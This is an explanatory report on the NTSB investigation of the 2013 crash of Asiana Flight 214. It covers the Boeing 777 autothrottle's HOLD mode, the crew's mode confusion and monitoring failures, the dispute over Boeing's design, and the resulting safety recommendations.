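# The NTSB investigation of Asiana Flight 214 and the pilots' confusion about the autothrottle

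## What happened on Flight 214, and why did the autothrottle stop controlling speed?

Asiana Airlines Flight 214 was a scheduled passenger flight from Seoul to San Francisco. At about 11:28 a.m. on 6 July 2013, the Boeing 777 came in too low and too slow and struck the seawall in front of runway 28L at San Francisco International Airport. Of the 307 people aboard, three died and 49 were seriously injured. The autothrottle moves the thrust levers to hold a chosen speed or thrust, but for more than a minute before the crash it had been in HOLD, a mode in which it does not move them. The pilots believed it was keeping the aircraft at its approach speed.

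The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that Congress has charged with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country. It determines the probable cause of each accident and recommends ways to prevent others, according to its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to Asiana's chief executive.

The impact tore off the tail, and the rest of the aircraft slid along the runway, spun about 330 degrees and came to rest beside it. A fire then started in the right engine, which had broken away. Two of the three passengers who died were not wearing seatbelts and fell from the aircraft as it broke up. The NTSB judged in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* that seatbelts would probably have saved them. Firefighters pulled the third from the cabin alive. About 98% of the passengers got out without help.

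Investigators found no fault in the aircraft that affected the approach. Roger Cox, who led the NTSB's work on how the crew operated the flight, wrote that "the automation worked exactly as designed" and that the crew misunderstood it (Cox, 2014, *Automation exceptions and flight path management*).

### How a 777 holds its speed

A pilot can control an airliner's speed with thrust or with pitch, the angle of the nose. With thrust fixed, raising the nose slows the aircraft and lowering it speeds the aircraft up. The 777's automation uses both methods, at different times.

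The autopilot moves the flight controls to follow the path or speed the pilots have selected. The autothrottle moves the thrust levers, and can do so whether the autopilot or a pilot is steering. The flight director draws bars on each pilot's display to show how to steer, and each pilot has a separate switch for it. Pilots enter a target altitude, speed or rate of descent on the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons in front of them. They also choose a mode there, which determines what the automation controls and how. The mode annunciator, a strip at the top of each pilot's main display, shows the active modes.

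Five modes matter for Flight 214.

| Mode | System | What it does | What controls speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V/S (vertical speed) | Autopilot and flight director | Climbs or descends at the selected rate | Thrust, with the autothrottle in SPD |
| FLCH SPD (flight level change speed) | Autopilot and flight director | Climbs or descends to the selected altitude | Pitch |
| SPD (speed) | Autothrottle | Adjusts thrust to hold the selected speed | Thrust |
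| THR (thrust) | Autothrottle | Sets thrust for the climb or descent | Pitch |
| HOLD | Autothrottle | Leaves the thrust levers where they are | Pitch, or nothing |

The autothrottle itself controls speed in only one of its three modes, SPD. This follows from the NTSB's description of the system, which Albright reproduces in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* along with the second-by-second record of the flight.

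During a normal descent in FLCH SPD, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers to idle and enters HOLD, which cuts power to the motors that move the levers, while the autopilot maintains the selected speed by raising or lowering the nose. Flight 214 was safely descending this way when the controller cleared it to approach the airport. The danger arises if HOLD stays on when pitch is no longer controlling speed.

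### A high approach

The pilot flying, in the left seat, was an experienced captain still in training on the 777. The pilot monitoring, in the right seat, was the instructor and commanded the flight. A relief first officer watched from a seat behind them.

The weather was clear, and the pilots could see the runway from more than 15 nautical miles (nm) away. Lacagnina (2014) recounts in *Mismanaged Descent* that the electronic glideslope, a radio beam that shows an aircraft's height relative to the correct descent path, was out of service, though the beam that gives left and right guidance was working. The crew therefore had to manage the descent by eye and from the instruments. A row of four lights beside the runway appeared white to a pilot who was too high and red to one who was too low, with two of each on the correct path. The cockpit's navigation display could also show a computed vertical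 path. The NTSB concluded that the missing glideslope should not have prevented a successful landing.

At about 14 nm from the runway, the aircraft was at 4,800 ft, only slightly above the desired 3-degree path. The controller then told the crew to slow to 180 knots and keep that speed until 5 nm from the airport. The pilot flying selected the lower speed with the autopilot still in FLCH SPD. In that mode the autopilot slows the aircraft by raising the nose, so the rate of descent dropped from about 900 ft per minute to about 300. The speedbrakes, panels on the wings that add drag, would have let the aircraft slow down without reducing its rate of descent so much, but the pilot flying did not use them.

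About 11.5 nm out, he changed to V/S and selected a descent of 1,000 ft per minute. The autothrottle automatically switched from HOLD to SPD, because engaging a new pitch mode is one of the events that end HOLD. Thrust then controlled speed for the next two and a half minutes. But the rate of descent was too low. As a rule of thumb, a 3-degree path loses about 300 ft per nautical mile. At a groundspeed of 200 knots, an aircraft covers about 3.3 nm a minute, so it has to descend about 1,000 ft a minute just to stay on the path. The aircraft was already above the path, and the selected rate was not enough to bring it back down.

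By the same rule, the aircraft should have been at about 2,550 ft (8.5 × 300) when it was 8.5 nm out, but it was at about 3,400 ft. The pilot monitoring remarked that they seemed a little high, and the pilot flying increased the selected descent rate to 1,500 ft per minute. That was the right correction, but it lasted less than half a minute. At 6.3 nm, where the rule gives 1,890 ft, the aircraft was at about 2,600 ft, and the crew went back to 1,000 ft per minute.

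The pilots crossed the final approach fix, a charted point 5.4 nm from the runway, at 2,250 ft, which was 450 ft above the chart's minimum of 1,800 ft. The rule of 300 ft per nautical mile gives 1,620 ft at that point, but this is slightly low because a true 3-degree slope loses 318 ft per nautical mile and crosses the start of the runway some way above the ground. The aircraft was therefore about 450 ft above the 3-degree slope.

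The mode confusion came late in an approach that was already going badly. Test pilots from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, later flew the approach in a simulator. When they started from the 5 nm point at Flight 214's height of 2,085 ft and speed of 174 knots, they could not reach a stable approach by 500 ft without descending faster than Asiana's manual allowed. When they started at the same speed but at 1,650 ft, on the path, they managed it every time. At the NTSB's board meeting in June 2014, Cox estimated that the crew had made 20 to 30 compounding errors from 14 miles out, according to AIN's *Asiana 214* (2014).

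### From SPD to HOLD in seven seconds

Soon after the final approach fix, the pilot flying set the target altitude to 3,000 ft. This was routine, since the aircraft would climb to that altitude in a go-around, when the crew breaks off a landing and adds thrust. In vertical speed (V/S) mode the setting had no effect, and the aircraft kept descending.

He then called for flaps 30, the landing setting for the panels that extend from the wing for slow flight. The aircraft was flying at 174 knots, above the 170-knot limit for flaps 30, so the pilot monitoring waited for it to slow down. During that wait, at 11:26:26, the autopilot mode changed from V/S to FLCH SPD.

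The pilot flying told investigators that he had considered pressing the FLCH button but could not recall whether he did. The NTSB concluded that he had pressed it. According to *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), William Bramble, the NTSB's human performance investigator, told a safety conference that the pilot flying expected FLCH SPD to cut thrust to a minimum so that the aircraft would descend and slow down faster. It would have reduced thrust if the target altitude had been below the aircraft, but he had apparently forgotten that he had set it to 3,000 ft, above the aircraft, less than a minute before. Boeing's training manual, quoted in SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, advised against using FLCH after the final approach fix.

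The aircraft was at about 1,550 ft, so FLCH SPD commanded a climb. The autothrottle switched from SPD to THR and began to push the levers forward. The autopilot started to raise the nose to slow the aircraft from 172 knots to the selected speed of 152. The flight recorder shows that the aircraft was still descending at about 1,000 ft per minute three seconds later, although some accounts say it was climbing at this point. The pilot flying stopped the climb almost as soon as it began.

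He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. He wanted to descend, and he believed the autothrottle would resume controlling speed once he let go of the levers. But in FLCH SPD, the autothrottle switches to HOLD when a pilot overrides the levers by hand. The mode changed when the levers reached idle at 11:26:33. A green box surrounded the word HOLD on the mode annunciators for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed it.

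Neither thrust nor pitch was now controlling the airplane's speed. Thrust stayed at idle because the autothrottle was in HOLD, and the pilot flying was using pitch to get back to the correct path and then stay on it. Five seconds later he selected 137 knots, the approach speed, on the mode control panel, but the autothrottle did not respond.

### The flight director switches

HOLD does not last for ever. By the NTSB's account any one of these events ends it:

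- the aircraft reaches the target altitude;
- a pilot engages a new pitch mode or a new autothrottle mode;
- a pilot turns off the switches that arm the autothrottle;
- a pilot pushes thrust beyond its limit;
- the autopilot is off and both flight director switches are off.

The crew came very close to doing the last of these. At 11:26:40, seven seconds after HOLD engaged, the pilot flying called "flight director off". Asiana's pilots had an informal practice on visual approaches of turning both flight directors off and then turning the pilot monitoring's back on. Both men told investigators that they had followed it, but the recorded data show that the pilot monitoring turned off the left switch, which belonged to the pilot flying, and that his own switch stayed on.

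With the autopilot already disconnected, had both flight director switches been off at the same time, the active modes would have cleared and the autothrottle would have gone into SPD mode. It would then have held 137 knots, according to the NTSB's accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The aircraft was still flying at about 160 knots, so thrust would presumably have stayed at idle for another half minute and increased as the speed reached 137, even if the crew hadn't noticed anything wrong.

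FLCH SPD and HOLD remained active. The pilot monitoring's bars still showed the pitch that would hold 137 knots, but the pilot flying no longer had any bars to follow. Neither Boeing's operations manual nor its training manual for the 777 mentioned that the switches could reset the autothrottle, according to *Operational Factors*, a set of slides for the NTSB's board meeting.

### Wake-up and its exception

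The 777 has a further protection against low speed, which pilots call wake-up. If the autothrottle is armed but not engaged and the speed stays below a threshold for one second, the autothrottle engages by itself and restores the selected speed. With flaps 30, the threshold is 8 knots below the reference speed, a landing speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. Flight 214's reference speed was 132 knots, so the threshold was 124 knots.

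The autothrottle's wake-up function does not work from HOLD, which Cox attributes to the mode's purpose. On older Boeing aircraft, a pilot who wanted to change thrust briefly had to disengage the autothrottle first. HOLD removes that step because the autothrottle stops controlling the levers when it detects the pilot moving them, and thrust then stays where the pilot sets it. The design treats idle thrust in HOLD as the pilot's decision, which a wake-up would override. John Cashman, a retired Boeing test pilot, defended the principle at an NTSB hearing, saying of the pilot, "We try to let him be the decider," the Lincoln Daily News reported. One dispute in the investigation was whether the principle suits a landing approach.

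### The last 77 seconds

The pilot flying lowered the nose to lose height, and at 1,000 ft the descent rate had increased to 1,500 ft per minute. It then reached 1,800 ft per minute, and the observer called out "sink rate" three times. The thrust levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds, and the aircraft hit the seawall seven seconds after that.

| Seconds before impact | Height (ft) | Speed (knots) | Event |
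|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1,000 | 151 | Aircraft still 243 ft above the 3-degree path |
| 35 | 500 | 137 | Descent of 1,200 ft per minute, thrust at idle |
| 30 | 400 | 134 | Runway lights show the correct path |
| 26 | 331 | 130 | Three of the four lights red |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | All four lights red |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | Low-speed alert sounds |
| 7 | about 90 | about 110 | Pilot monitoring pushes the levers forward |
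| 3 | 39 | 103 | Stall warning active, lowest speed |
| 0 | seawall | 106 | Main landing gear and rear fuselage strike |

Asiana's procedures required the crew to go around if the approach was not stable at 500 ft. At that height, Flight 214's speed was exactly right and the aircraft was only slightly high, but it would soon be too slow and too low. Thrust and descent rate were better signs of whether the approach was stable. The engines were turning at 24% of their rated speed, when a steady approach needs about 56%. At 137 knots an aircraft covers 2.3 nm a minute and should descend about 700 ft in that time, but Flight 214 was descending at 1,200 ft a minute.

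Within seconds the airplane sank through the correct glide path. The pilot flying raised the nose to stop it from going lower, but with the engines at idle, this could only maintain height by losing speed. The nose rose from about 2 degrees above the horizon to about 7 and eventually to 12, and the speed kept falling. At 114 knots, an alert system that Boeing had designed for cruising flight sounded a chime and lit a caution light. The NTSB estimated that this was about the last moment when a go-around could still have worked.

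The pilot monitoring pushed the levers forward about four seconds later. Jet engines take time to speed up from idle. The stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, was already active when the engines had reached only about 50%. The pilot monitoring called "go around" two seconds before impact. The engines were at 92% when the aircraft hit the wall.

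Wake-up would have begun adding power about 20 seconds before impact, some nine seconds before the low-speed alert and 13 seconds before the pilot monitoring moved the levers. The speed fell from 130 knots at 26 seconds before impact to 122 at 19 seconds, so it must have passed the 124-knot threshold at about 21 seconds, when the aircraft was some 250 ft up. Allowing one second for the system to respond gives about 20 seconds, which is also the NTSB's figure. The NTSB found that the added power may have prevented the accident.

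## Why did three pilots fail to notice?

The crew of Flight 214 misunderstood what the autothrottle would do, missed the change to HOLD on their displays, and then did not watch the airspeed as it fell. These failures had different causes. Even a pilot who understood HOLD could have missed the word on the display, and looking at the airspeed and pushing the thrust levers forward would have kept the plane safe whether or not the pilot knew about HOLD.

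None of the three pilots was a novice. According to Lacagnina, the pilot flying had 9,684 flight hours, including 3,729 in command, but only 33.5 on the 777, over eight flights since 16 June. The pilot monitoring had 12,307 hours, including 3,208 on the 777, but had never flown as an instructor before. The observer had been a 777 first officer since March 2012.

### What the pilots believed

The pilot flying told investigators that he thought the autothrottle was always working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot worried about landing before crash in San Francisco* (2013). He also expected it to apply go-around thrust if the aircraft reached its minimum speed, as the alpha floor protection does on the Airbus A320, which he had flown as a captain since 2007. The interview extracts in Albright show that he had followed Asiana's training program but was not confident he understood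 the system and thought he needed to study more.

Some of his instructors did not know how the autothrottle would behave either. Investigators asked four Asiana captains who trained pilots on the 777 during passenger flights what it would do if a pilot descending through 2,000 ft, with a target altitude of 3,000 ft, pressed FLCH and then pulled the levers back. Two correctly answered that it would go into HOLD and stay there until the pilot selected another pitch mode. One said that it would stay in SPD and push the levers forward again, and one did not know.

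Investigators also asked Asiana's 777 chief pilot and four training captains when the autothrottle would not protect against low speed. The chief pilot and three of the captains named HOLD, but one of those three had learned this only after the crash. A contract instructor who had taught Asiana's pilots in the simulator since 2006 did not learn it until Boeing updated the 777 manual in 2012. By the time of these interviews, everyone at the airline had reason to read up on HOLD, so its pilots probably knew less on the day of the accident than the answers suggest.

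Cox traced the misunderstanding to three gaps in what pilots were taught. Boeing's operations manual was unclear about the exception to wake-up, Asiana's training slides left it out, and the simulator session demonstrated wake-up without showing how HOLD could prevent it. Robert Sumwalt, a member of the NTSB's board who later chaired it, recalled in an article for Informa Markets that the demonstration had impressed the pilot flying. Asiana's chief pilot told investigators that the exception was in Boeing's manual, and the NTSB faulted Boeing for describing the system inadequately, so Sumwalt overstated the problem when he wrote that Boeing's manuals did not mention the exception.

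One Asiana ground instructor had seen the autothrottle fail to hold speed on three occasions and warned his students about it. He told investigators that the pilot flying was one of those students. He called the behavior an "anomaly" and thought Boeing's manual should describe it more explicitly. At the conference Rosenkrans covered, Cox said that Asiana had neither changed its own manuals nor asked Boeing about the behavior. Sumwalt thought that the instructor might have mentioned the problem only in passing, and that the word "anomaly" showed he did not understand it either. A student who hears about an odd fault will still expect the autothrottle to work nearly every time, unless he learns that overriding the levers in FLCH SPD always stops it.

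Pilots outside Asiana were confused too. In 2010 an FAA test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 was flying a Boeing 787, whose autothrottle has essentially the same logic. He was alarmed to find that it did not hold speed in HOLD. Boeing then put clearer guidance in the 787's manuals. Sumwalt wrote in his partial dissent from the NTSB's report that Boeing did nothing for the 777, although the simulator instructor's account of the 2012 update suggests otherwise. Four years after the crash, Sumwalt asked a United Airlines 777 captain whether wake-up works from HOLD, and the captain got it wrong.

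According to AIN, Cox replied at the board meeting that Boeing's widebody aircraft had used the same autothrottle logic since the early 1980s. If misunderstanding of it was as common as Sumwalt believed, many crews since then had presumably caught the resulting problems by watching their speed.

To put the pilot flying's gaps in knowledge in context, Bramble cited a 2012 study of how pilots learn. About 60% of the pilots surveyed said they did not feel comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown passengers for about three months. They estimated that 42% of what they learned about it came from those flights rather than the classroom. The pilot flying had been flying the 777 for less than three weeks. The study was probably by Barbara Holder, a Boeing researcher. FlightGlobal reported similar results from Holder's study, in which 63% of pilots struggled with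 the flight management system, the computer that holds the route, until they had used it in service for three to six months. Both sets of figures come from pilots' impressions, not tests of their knowledge.

### The missed change to HOLD

The mode annunciators showed HOLD for about 70 seconds. A green box around the mode marked the change for only the first ten seconds, while the pilots were busy with the approach speed and the flight director.

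After that, nothing marked HOLD as new. It had also been on the displays for at least two minutes during the earlier, normal part of the descent, so it looked normal. To see the danger, a pilot had to connect HOLD with the fact that the autopilot was off and nobody was following the flight director's pitch commands.

Albright doubts that the annunciation was as obvious as investigators tend to assume, because pilots have so much else to look at on the display. He considers the thrust levers a better cue, since a pilot who keeps a hand on them can feel that they are at idle. He suspects that the pilot flying did not have his hand there. Cox says none of the three pilots could later remember where the levers had been.

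The pilot flying did not announce that he had selected FLCH SPD, though a callout might have alerted the others. The crew had been lax about such callouts throughout the approach, and the NTSB thought this was probably why he omitted this one. The pilot monitoring was busy with the flaps and moved the flap lever three seconds after the mode changed.

Training also blurred the two men's roles. Bramble said the pilot monitoring was starting more actions than his role called for, while the pilot flying was more deferential than normal. This disrupted the routine in which one pilot selects and announces a mode and the other checks it.

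The NTSB called the missed annunciation "not surprising" because research shows that pilots often overlook mode changes, especially unexpected ones. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, told Claims Journal (2014) that researchers had studied pilots' misunderstandings of automation for 20 years. He compared the crash with the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 near Amsterdam, which killed nine people.

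In a survey published in AeroSafety World (2010), Hemant Bhana asked 276 pilots at a US airline how consistently they kept track of the engaged mode after a distraction, such as reprogramming the flight management system. About 62% said they did so 86 to 100% of the time, 26% said 61 to 85%, and 12% said 60% or less. More than a third therefore reported losing track at least 15% of the time. The true rate of lapses is probably higher, because pilots who miss a mode often never find out.

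### Watching the airspeed

The speed fell below the selected 137 knots at about 500 ft, 35 seconds before impact. Bramble said that the pilot monitoring took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the pilot flying took at least 24. The pilot monitoring recalled seeing about 120 knots at 200 ft, which the aircraft reached 18 seconds before impact, 17 seconds after the speed fell below 137 knots. The low-speed alert sounded 11 seconds before impact, 24 seconds after the speed fell below 137 knots, so the pilot flying may not have noticed until the alert or later. He told investigators that a bright light outside had briefly blinded him, and that he saw the low airspeed when he looked down at his instruments. The pilot monitoring saw no such light.

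The NTSB gave four reasons for the poor monitoring: expectancy, increased workload, fatigue and automation reliance.

Expectancy means that people look where they expect something to need their attention. The pilots thought the autothrottle was controlling speed, so they watched the flight path, which they knew was wrong. Sumwalt pointed out that pulling back to regain the glide path would have worked on the A320. It would also have worked on a 777 with the autothrottle in SPD mode.

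The crew's workload was high because they had to lose height and speed at the same time, close to the runway. Between 700 and 600 ft, they had to prompt the controller for a landing clearance. The pilot monitoring then ran the landing checklist while the pilot flying tried to slow a rapid descent, and during this time the speed dropped below target.

The pilot flying also made a drop in speed harder to feel through the control column. Pilots trim an aircraft to hold a given speed without any force on the column, and if the speed then drops, they have to pull to keep the nose up. The pilot flying did not trim below 170 knots, according to the NTSB's slides, so at the approach speed he was already pulling with 15 to 20 lb (7 to 9 kg). Bramble explained that an increase from 20 to 23 lb is much harder to notice than one from zero to 5 or 10 lb.

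Fatigue is the hardest of the four to weigh. The aircraft crashed at about 3:30 a.m. Seoul time, when the pilots' bodies were prepared for sleep. Both had rested in the cabin for about five hours during the flight, but the pilot flying had slept too little beforehand. The NTSB concluded only that fatigue "likely degraded their performance".

### From noticing to acting

The pilot monitoring saw the low speed 18 seconds before impact but did not move the thrust levers until seven seconds before. A go-around could have worked until about 11 seconds before impact, so he had about seven seconds to save the aircraft after he noticed. He recalled thinking that the autothrottle might not be working, but he said "it's low". The pilot flying apparently took this to mean height and pulled back on the column, which slowed the aircraft further. The observer remembered noticing the low speed at about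 the same height as the pilot monitoring had. The recording contains no clear warning about speed until the pilot monitoring said "speed" as he reached for the levers.

The NTSB attributed the delay to surprise, nonstandard communication and confusion over roles. Each pilot believed the other was responsible for starting a go-around, possibly because Asiana's policies were inconsistent about who had the authority. The pilot flying was also afraid that he would fail his training flight if the runway lights went from three reds to four. He had kept his fears about the landing from the other pilots, according to Wings Magazine's *San Francisco crash highlights cockpit culture flaws* (2013).

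Asiana's procedures required the crew to go around at 500 ft because the approach was unstable, but they continued. The NTSB noted that pilots continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing, so continuing was ordinary. That figure does not explain why the crew delayed going around below 200 ft, when all four PAPI lights were red and the pilot monitoring knew that the aircraft was slow.

Asiana's pilots were generally willing to break off a landing. While the glideslope at San Francisco was out of service, they made more go-arounds than any other airline's pilots, according to a Wall Street Journal count that NYCAviation cites. This may also mean that they found visual approaches there unusually difficult.

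### Automation reliance or poor flying?

The NTSB used "automation reliance" to explain the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed and thrust, but not the high approach, the choice of FLCH SPD or the late go-around. In a passage that Sumwalt quotes, it explained that people monitor a highly reliable system less closely once they trust it and have manual tasks competing for their attention. It concluded that the crew's monitoring "appears to fit this pattern". Bramble called the phenomenon pervasive and said that practice and training do little to eliminate it.

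Asiana's policy encouraged this reliance. The airline told pilots to use as much automation as possible and to leave the autopilot and autothrottle on from soon after takeoff until the end of the flight or close to it. The chief pilot said he would not recommend turning the autopilot off eight miles from the airport at 2,800 ft. Nearly 20% of Asiana's 777 landings were automatic, whereas Sumwalt remembered that as an airline pilot he had used automatic landing only in poor visibility. A contract simulator instructor told investigators that manual flying was a "big scare for everybody" at Asiana because pilots worried about doing something wrong.

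A joint FAA and industry group was already studying such problems when Flight 214 crashed. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), whose members included Woods and representatives of Boeing, Airbus and several airlines, delivered 29 findings and 18 recommendations two months after the crash. It had analyzed accidents, pilots' incident reports and observations of airline flights. The group found that automation had contributed greatly to aviation's safety record, but also, as Cox summarized, that pilots sometimes relied on automation too much and could be reluctant to intervene. It advised airlines to base their policies on managing the flight path rather than on automated systems.

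Albright rejects overreliance on automation as the explanation and thinks the crew simply flew badly, and there is good evidence for this. They were far too high before the autothrottle played any part, and they could have fixed that by adding drag earlier. In its slides, the NTSB described the pilot flying as "experienced but lacked critical flying skills". One of three instructors who had flown with him on the 777 thought he monitored poorly and didn't follow several standard procedures, though another rated him above average.

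Albright also argues that a culture of deference at Korean airlines made the others hesitate to correct a more senior pilot. This explanation fits the flight poorly because the pilot monitoring was in command, the observer called out "sink rate" three times, and, by Bramble's account, the pilot flying was the unusually deferential one.

Poor flying explains the high approach better than it explains the idle thrust. All three pilots told investigators that they had expected the autothrottle to engage and hold the approach speed, and one of them had more than 3,000 hours on the 777. Even the failure to trim may have been a habit from the A320, which the pilot flying had not needed to trim by hand. FlightGlobal reported that Sumwalt told the board meeting he did not believe this was "a case of crew competency". But Cox said the crew would have landed safely if they had set normal approach thrust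 at 500 ft, whatever they believed about the autothrottle.

The two explanations share a cause in Asiana's policy, under which pilots learned to trust the automation and got little practice flying without it. The NTSB judged that the pilot flying would most likely have trimmed the airplane better, noticed that the speed was falling and added power if he had done more manual flying during his 777 training.

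Asiana was not unusual in discouraging manual flight. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* reports that only 36% of pilots in a 2019 International Air Transport Association survey said their airline's policy supported it without restrictions. In a more recent survey, described in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, some pilots said their airlines prohibited manual practice on passenger flights. Others said they avoided it for fear that flight data monitoring would show them exceeding the airline's limits.

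## What did the NTSB blame and recommend, and what changed?

The NTSB blamed the crew for the crash and listed the complexity of the 777's automation as a contributing factor. It adopted its report and 27 recommendations on 24 June 2014.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists four failures by the crew, in the order in which they happened:

- The crew mismanaged the descent.
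- The pilot flying unintentionally turned off automatic speed control.
- The crew did not monitor airspeed adequately.
- The crew delayed the go-around after realizing that the aircraft was too low and too slow.

At the conference Rosenkrans covered, Bramble said investigators also considered a fifth failure, which the statement only implies: none of the three pilots detected the pilot flying's error.

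The NTSB then named five contributing factors:

- The autothrottle, autopilot and flight director were complex, and Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described them inadequately. This made mode error more likely, meaning that a pilot acts as if the system were in a different mode.
- The crew's communication and coordination in using these systems were nonstandard.
- The pilot flying had not had enough training in planning and flying visual approaches.
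- The instructor did not supervise him adequately.
- The crew was tired, which probably degraded their performance.

The NTSB could have made the autothrottle's design part of the cause, or left it out of the findings and mentioned it only in recommendations. Claims Journal's *Boeing's Automation Eyed in Asiana Crash Investigation* reported that, the day before the vote, the agency was still debating how to treat the design. A finding that the equipment had confused the pilots could expose Boeing to greater liability in lawsuits.

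The probable cause covers what the crew did, and the contributing factors help explain why. The pilot flying's loss of automatic speed control appears in both lists because he turned it off himself, but unintentionally, and the system's complexity made that mistake more likely. The NTSB did not say how much more likely, or whether the crash would have happened with a simpler autothrottle.

The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the design was at fault or only Boeing's and Asiana's descriptions of it. The summary of the NTSB's accident report is clearer because it calls for both a less complex design and better training. Associated Press' *Pilot mismanagement cause of Flight 214 crash* (2014) called it an "unusual step" for the board to fault the autothrottle's complexity.

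All four board members supported the recommendations to the FAA and Asiana, but Sumwalt filed a partial dissent from the report. AOPA's *'The human must be the boss'* noted that the members did not seem to fully agree on how far to go to prevent a similar crash.

### The dispute over the design

Boeing and Asiana had each sent the NTSB their proposed conclusions in March 2014. Both held the pilots primarily responsible, but Boeing thought the crew was solely at fault.

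Asiana objected to three features of the aircraft, according to AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design*. The airline said that inconsistent logic had disabled the low-speed protection, that the aircraft gave inadequate warning when the autothrottle stopped controlling speed, and that the low-speed alert came too late for a crew to recover on approach. It wanted the FAA to require Boeing to change the alert.

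Boeing replied that the crew had "numerous cues", visual and tactile, that the speed was falling and the thrust was wrong, and that these cues should have prompted a go-around. After the board's decision, the company said it "respectfully disagrees" that the automation contributed to the crash. In a statement quoted in *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings* (Thomas, 2014), Boeing said that all the airplane's systems had performed as designed. It added that the automated system had been used successfully for more than 200 million flight hours on several models, with more than 55 million safe landings.

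The NTSB criticized the design because it could leave pilots unsure whether the autothrottle was controlling speed, even when the systems worked perfectly. No one disputed that the systems had performed as designed.

The safety record is a stronger argument because it shows that the system very rarely leads to a crash, and the 777 had flown for 18 years without a fatal one. But HOLD becomes dangerous on approach only in unusual circumstances like Flight 214's, and Boeing's figures do not show how many of the 55 million landings involved such circumstances. The figures also treat any landing in which a pilot misunderstood the mode but noticed the low speed in time as a success.

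Cox's point that Boeing had used the same logic since the 767 has the same weakness. When the NTSB asked the head of training at a large 777 operator whether crews widely knew about the exception to wake-up, the trainer replied, "I don't think it was widely known at all", FlightGlobal reported. Sumwalt cited this reply at the board meeting to argue that the crew's competence was not the issue.

An FAA test pilot ran into the same behavior on a 787 in 2010, which is further evidence against blaming Asiana's training alone. Stephen Boyd, an FAA manager, described the flight at the NTSB's hearing in December 2013. The pilot had to interrupt a flight level change to avoid other traffic, which left the autothrottle in HOLD. He noticed the speed falling and let it continue to "see what would happen", because he expected wake-up to add thrust. It did not, and he eventually added thrust himself.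 Boyd explained that the autothrottle could not wake up because it "was already awake". In HOLD it is still engaged but does not move the levers.

The European Aviation Safety Agency also noticed the exception after making six validation flights in the 787 in May 2011. In its debriefing document, the agency accepted that the certification rules did not require wake-up. But it warned that pilots might find the exceptions inconsistent, and that inconsistent automation had contributed strongly to past accidents. It advised that Boeing would make the aircraft safer by avoiding such exceptions.

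So US and European regulators knew about the behavior at least two years before the crash, although on a different model. The test pilot's flight gives Boeing's argument some support, because he shared the Asiana pilot's mistaken belief and still noticed the falling speed. But a test pilot watching to see what a system will do is much more likely to notice than a crew trying to correct a bad approach.

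### The recommendations on automation

Of the 27 recommendations, 14 dealt with injuries, evacuation slides, firefighting and the airport's emergency response. In another, the NTSB asked Asiana to have experienced instructors observe new ones until they were proficient. The remaining 12 concerned the automation and how pilots use it.

| Number | Addressed to | What the NTSB asked for |
|---|---|---|
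| A-14-37, -38 | FAA | Require Boeing to develop better 777 training on autothrottle modes and wake-up, and require airlines to provide it |
| A-14-39, -40 | FAA | Require Boeing to include the exceptions to low-speed protection in its stall protection demonstration, and require airlines to use the new version |
| A-14-41 | FAA | Convene experts to identify the best ways to train pilots on automation |
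| A-14-42 | FAA | Review how the 777 controls airspeed and use the results to write design guidance for manufacturers |
| A-14-43 | FAA | Have specialists develop design requirements for low energy alerts |
| A-14-52 | Asiana | Reinforce the procedures for using the mode control panel and making callouts |
| A-14-54 | Asiana | Tell pilots to turn off both flight director switches on a visual approach if they have disconnected the autopilot and are not following the flight director |
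| A-14-55 | Asiana | Provide for more manual flying, in training and on passenger flights |
| A-14-56 | Boeing | State in the 777 operations manual that the autothrottle goes to SPD when the autopilot and both flight director switches are off |
| A-14-57 | Boeing | Develop and evaluate a change to its widebody aircraft that would help keep them from getting too low and slow |

The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, so it addressed many of them to the FAA, which regulates Boeing and US airlines. In its letter, the NTSB asked the FAA to reply within 90 days.

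### Training and procedures

Recommendation A-14-39 addressed the simulator demonstration that had left out the exception to wake-up. Better training of this kind could correct a pilot's beliefs about HOLD. It would probably do less to improve airspeed monitoring, given Bramble's view that practice and training do little to eliminate overreliance on automation.

The flight director recommendation, A-14-54, is more practical because it resets the autothrottle even if the pilots don't know it is in HOLD. The NTSB also recommended it because pilots do not need the flight director's guidance on a visual approach and may find it distracting. But the procedure still depends on the crew carrying it out correctly, which Flight 214's pilots wrongly believed they had done.

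Asiana said in June 2014 that it had already implemented the training recommendations, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. The airline also agreed that the automation's complexity had been a factor. Cox told the safety conference later that year that Asiana had added straight-in visual approaches to its syllabus. Outside the simulator, the pilot flying had never flown such an approach in a 777 without a glideslope, so this addressed a gap unrelated to HOLD. It is unclear how much manual flying Asiana's pilots went on to do.

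It is also unclear whether the FAA ever required the new 777 training. But in August 2015 ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training, addressed the wider problem of mode awareness. Its *Recommendation 15-11* was that the FAA strongly encourage airlines to train pilots to select, interpret and anticipate automation modes. Pilots would have to identify the modes that control speed with pitch, of which FLCH SPD is one, and know how those modes relate to the autothrottle. The committee was following up the 2013 report by the FAA and industry working group, and did not mention Flight 214. It cited incident reports, observations of airline flights and recorded flight data, all of which showed that pilots lacked mode awareness.

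A later recommendation, 17-1, dealt with automation that is in a state the pilots did not intend. The ACT ARC committee advised airlines to identify the known states of this kind for each aircraft type and to train pilots to recover by flying manually. For a crew in HOLD at idle thrust, that would mean pushing the thrust levers forward before working out the mode.

In November 2022 the FAA issued an advisory circular on flight path management, which covers manual flying, the use of automated systems and monitoring. The circular is guidance that airlines do not have to follow.

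### The design review and changes to the 777

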